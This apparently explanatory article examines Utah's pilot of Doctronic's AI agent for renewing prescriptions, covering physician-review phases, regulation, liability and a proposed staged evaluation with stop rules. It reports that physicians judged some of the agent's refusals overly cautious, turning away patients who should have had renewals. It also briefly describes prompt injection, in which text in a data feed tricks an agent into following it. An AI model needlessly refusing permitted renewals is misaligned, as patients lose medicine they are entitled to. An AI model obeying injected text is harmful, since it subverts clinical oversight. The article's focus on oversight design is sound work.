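A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent then checks Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Next, it asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness, and whether the drug is working. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new drug or change the treatment.

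The agreement reduces supervision in steps. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards, and from then on they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that physicians will check 10% of cases in the second phase, which would remove most of the protection that phase was meant to provide.

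In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They agreed with 69% of its refusals on clinical grounds and called the rest overly cautious. If that split applies to all refusals, 1,000 requests would divide roughly as follows.

| Agent's decision | Physician agreed | Physician did not agree | Total |
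|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Do not renew | 193 | 87 | 280 |

When the first physician wanted more information before renewing, a second reviewed the case. Of the recommended renewals, 97% had approval from at least one physician. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because second physicians apparently did not check renewals the first had approved, and they might have objected to some of those.

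Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, although the state has begun an independent review. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help some of the 87 patients the agent needlessly turned away, but it could also let through renewals that the agent now rightly stops. If the agent is retuned, physicians should therefore go back to reviewing its renewals before they are issued.

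About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. In cases of disagreement, the company had rated the risk from none to "minor-to-moderate". This is reassuring, but the pilot was still in its first phase of 250 patients, and no serious harm among 250 patients is compatible with a serious-harm rate of up to 1.2%. A physician had also authorised every renewal, so the record doesn't show how safe the agent would be alone. The office added that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

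The evidence before launch had a similar weakness. Doctronic's proposal cites a comparison of the agent with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The agent's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on whether an old treatment still suits the patient. Running the agent silently on renewal requests would have provided much better evidence.

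### What official bodies require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that counts as a device. Federal law exempts some software that gives health professionals advice, if they can review the reasons for that advice and do not have to rely mainly on it. An agent that issues prescriptions before any professional sees them does not easily fit this exemption.

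The law professor Sara Gerke, quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether an AI system that prescribes needs FDA review and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A company can therefore run such a pilot even though neither question is settled.

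The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. An independent body must assess it before sale, and the manufacturer must supply a clinical evaluation. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in class III, the strictest. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties such as human oversight and record-keeping, but these did not yet apply to medical devices at the end of 2026. Neither law sets a benchmark score that an agent must reach.

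Utah asks applicants for any evidence that a product will work, such as published studies, testing before launch or FDA clearance (Utah Department of Commerce, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*). It then negotiates terms for each pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has approved a company called Legion to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. In September 2026, a company called Nolla Health started the first pilot in which an AI issues new prescriptions, for topical acne treatments.

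| Pilot | Review before issue | Review after issue | Required agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals of about 190 drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients, then 5% to 10% a month | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then monthly samples | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily, then weekly samples | No figure reported |

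Both Doctronic's 91% and the more generous 97% would fail Legion's first requirement. The drugs differ and the state may count agreement differently, but Utah has not said what figure Doctronic would need. Even Legion's requirement counts all disagreements equally, allowing four in the first 250 requests whether the agent was too cautious or renewed a dangerous drug each time.

In the autumn, Utah approved two more pilots, one for authorising refills and one for designing pelvic floor exercises. Neither had begun by early October. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the new pilots could eventually operate without human review.

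Responsibility for mistakes is also unsettled. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be held liable for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the damages limit for renewals in the pilot. The legal scholar Michelle Mello told Marketplace, in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), that courts had not yet decided whether the company behind an AI bears the responsibility that a prescribing doctor normally does.

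Voluntary guidance also has gaps. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) sorts measures for testing agents, including MedAgentBench, into a grid of six kinds of action and six kinds of risk. CHAI marks 32 gaps where it has no measure. It also has no measure designed specifically to test how agents read and interpret health data, or how they pass information to people and other agents. A renewal agent does both when it reads a dispensing record and passes a difficult case to a physician. CHAI also marks a gap for every kind of action under prompt injection, in which text in a document or data feed tricks an agent into following it as an instruction.

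### The cost of waiting

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the agent was in use. It argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, the side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without that review, a patient may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

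In reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal, and called each agreement "a controlled test". The state supervises the pilot and can stop it, but the agreement doesn't provide for a control group, so the pilot can't establish whether patients fare better or worse than they would with ordinary renewals.

The case against waiting is that current care has faults. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate in its memorandum that links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little review, and pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill based only on the dispensing record. The office argues that requiring a full health record for every AI renewal would hold the agent to a standard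 that ordinary care often fails to meet.

This is a serious argument, but a renewal agent could prevent far fewer than the 125,000 deaths. People also miss medicines because they forget or dislike the side effects. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to trouble getting a prescription, and that share includes people who can't afford the drug.

The office also concedes that few precise national data exist on how carefully doctors review renewals, and that a full record matters most in long-term illness. It answers that the list already leaves out drugs that need regular laboratory tests. Yet in the same memorandum it asks for current laboratory results before the agent renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and for a recent blood test with the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list. It also recommends removing flecainide,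 a heart-rhythm drug. The board's objection is therefore strong for some drugs, and a single permission covering about 190 drugs was too broad.

The two sides disagree partly because nobody has measured the harms they are weighing. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients whose prescriptions are about to expire, 100 would go without their medicine for a time and two of those would come to serious harm. If an agent halves the number who go without, it prevents one serious harm per 1,000 patients, so it does more good than harm only if its own mistakes cause fewer than one. To rule out a rate of one per 1,000, reviewers would need to see about 3,000 patients with no serious harm from the agent's mistakes. That is more than twice the 1,250 patients in the two phases that Utah planned to review in full.

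The harm from delay also depends on what is being delayed. If the agent prepares a renewal and a physician quickly approves it, the patient already avoids waiting weeks for an appointment. Removing the physician then saves the physician's time but may get the medicine to the patient only slightly sooner. The harm from missed medication is therefore a strong reason to start supervised renewals quickly, but a much weaker reason to end supervision before a trial. This would change if too few physicians were available to keep up with the drafts, so a pilot should record how long patients wait for approval.

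A trial need not delay the benefits much either. A state that can't introduce the agent everywhere at once could randomize the order in which clinics get it and use those still waiting as the comparison group.

### A decision on prescription renewals

Suppose a group of clinics wants an agent to renew medicines for adults with long-term conditions. The agent has access to the clinics' full records, though Doctronic's agreement does not require such access. The figures below are examples, and the clinics would have to set their own with clinicians and patients.

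The agent must first pass a benchmark made for this role. The tasks include missing test results, server timeouts that could cause duplicate prescriptions, and patients who should not get a renewal, such as a pregnant woman who takes the blood pressure drug lisinopril. The agent then runs silently on 1,000 live requests. Independent clinicians review its decisions and must find none likely to cause serious harm and no more than 2% wrong.

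Next, the agent drafts renewals for 3,000 patients, and a clinician must approve each one. The clinics count a dangerous draft as a failure even if the clinician stopped it, because the agent will later issue some renewals without review. They also require clinicians to catch at least 90% of planted errors, since some drugs will always need approval.

Finally, a trial randomly assigns 1,800 patients to the agent or to ordinary renewals. The agent issues renewals itself, and a clinician checks each one within a day. The agent passes if fewer of its patients run out of medicine than in the ordinary group and the trial shows no sign of extra injuries. A trial of that size could miss a small rise in serious injuries, so monitoring has to continue afterwards.

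If the agent passes every stage, the clinics grant a separate permission for each drug.

| Drug | Permission | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, for blood pressure | The agent renews alone for up to 90 days | Unchanged dose, recent normal blood pressure, no new symptoms |
| Lisinopril, for blood pressure | The agent renews alone for up to 90 days | As for amlodipine, plus normal kidney and potassium results within the past year and no pregnancy |
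| Apixaban, a blood thinner | The agent drafts and a clinician approves | Questions about bleeding, planned operations and other drugs, plus current kidney results |
| Flecainide, for heart rhythm | None | A clinician handles the whole renewal |

If a condition is not met, or the agent can't establish whether it is, a clinician decides. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, likewise want explicit clinician approval for high-impact decisions. They also recommend tracking how often clinicians override an agent, unusual patterns in its actions, and differences between patient groups.

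Random samples alone would find rare errors slowly. If the agent issues 1,000 renewals a month and two are dangerous, a 10% sample has a 19% chance of including at least one of them. The clinics should therefore also review every renewal that precedes an emergency visit, a hospital admission or a query from a pharmacist.

Doctronic's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time, but it does not specify an injury or error rate that would require the state to do so. The clinics should decide in advance which events would lead them to withdraw permission, because it is harder to agree on a limit after the agent has crossed it.

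| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A renewal for the wrong patient, at a changed dose or of a drug not on the list | Stop all independent renewals the same day |
| A death or hospital admission that a renewal probably caused | Stop independent renewals of that drug until independent clinicians finish a review |
| More than 2% of sampled renewals judged wrong in a month | Return to approval of every renewal |
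| A new language model, new instructions or a change in how readily the agent approves | Return to silent running, then to approval |

Withdrawing the permission must not leave patients without medicine. The clinics need enough staff on call to take over the agent's pending requests, and an arrangement with pharmacists to supply patients in the meantime. In Utah, pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many regular medicines, either a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed, without waiting for the prescriber.
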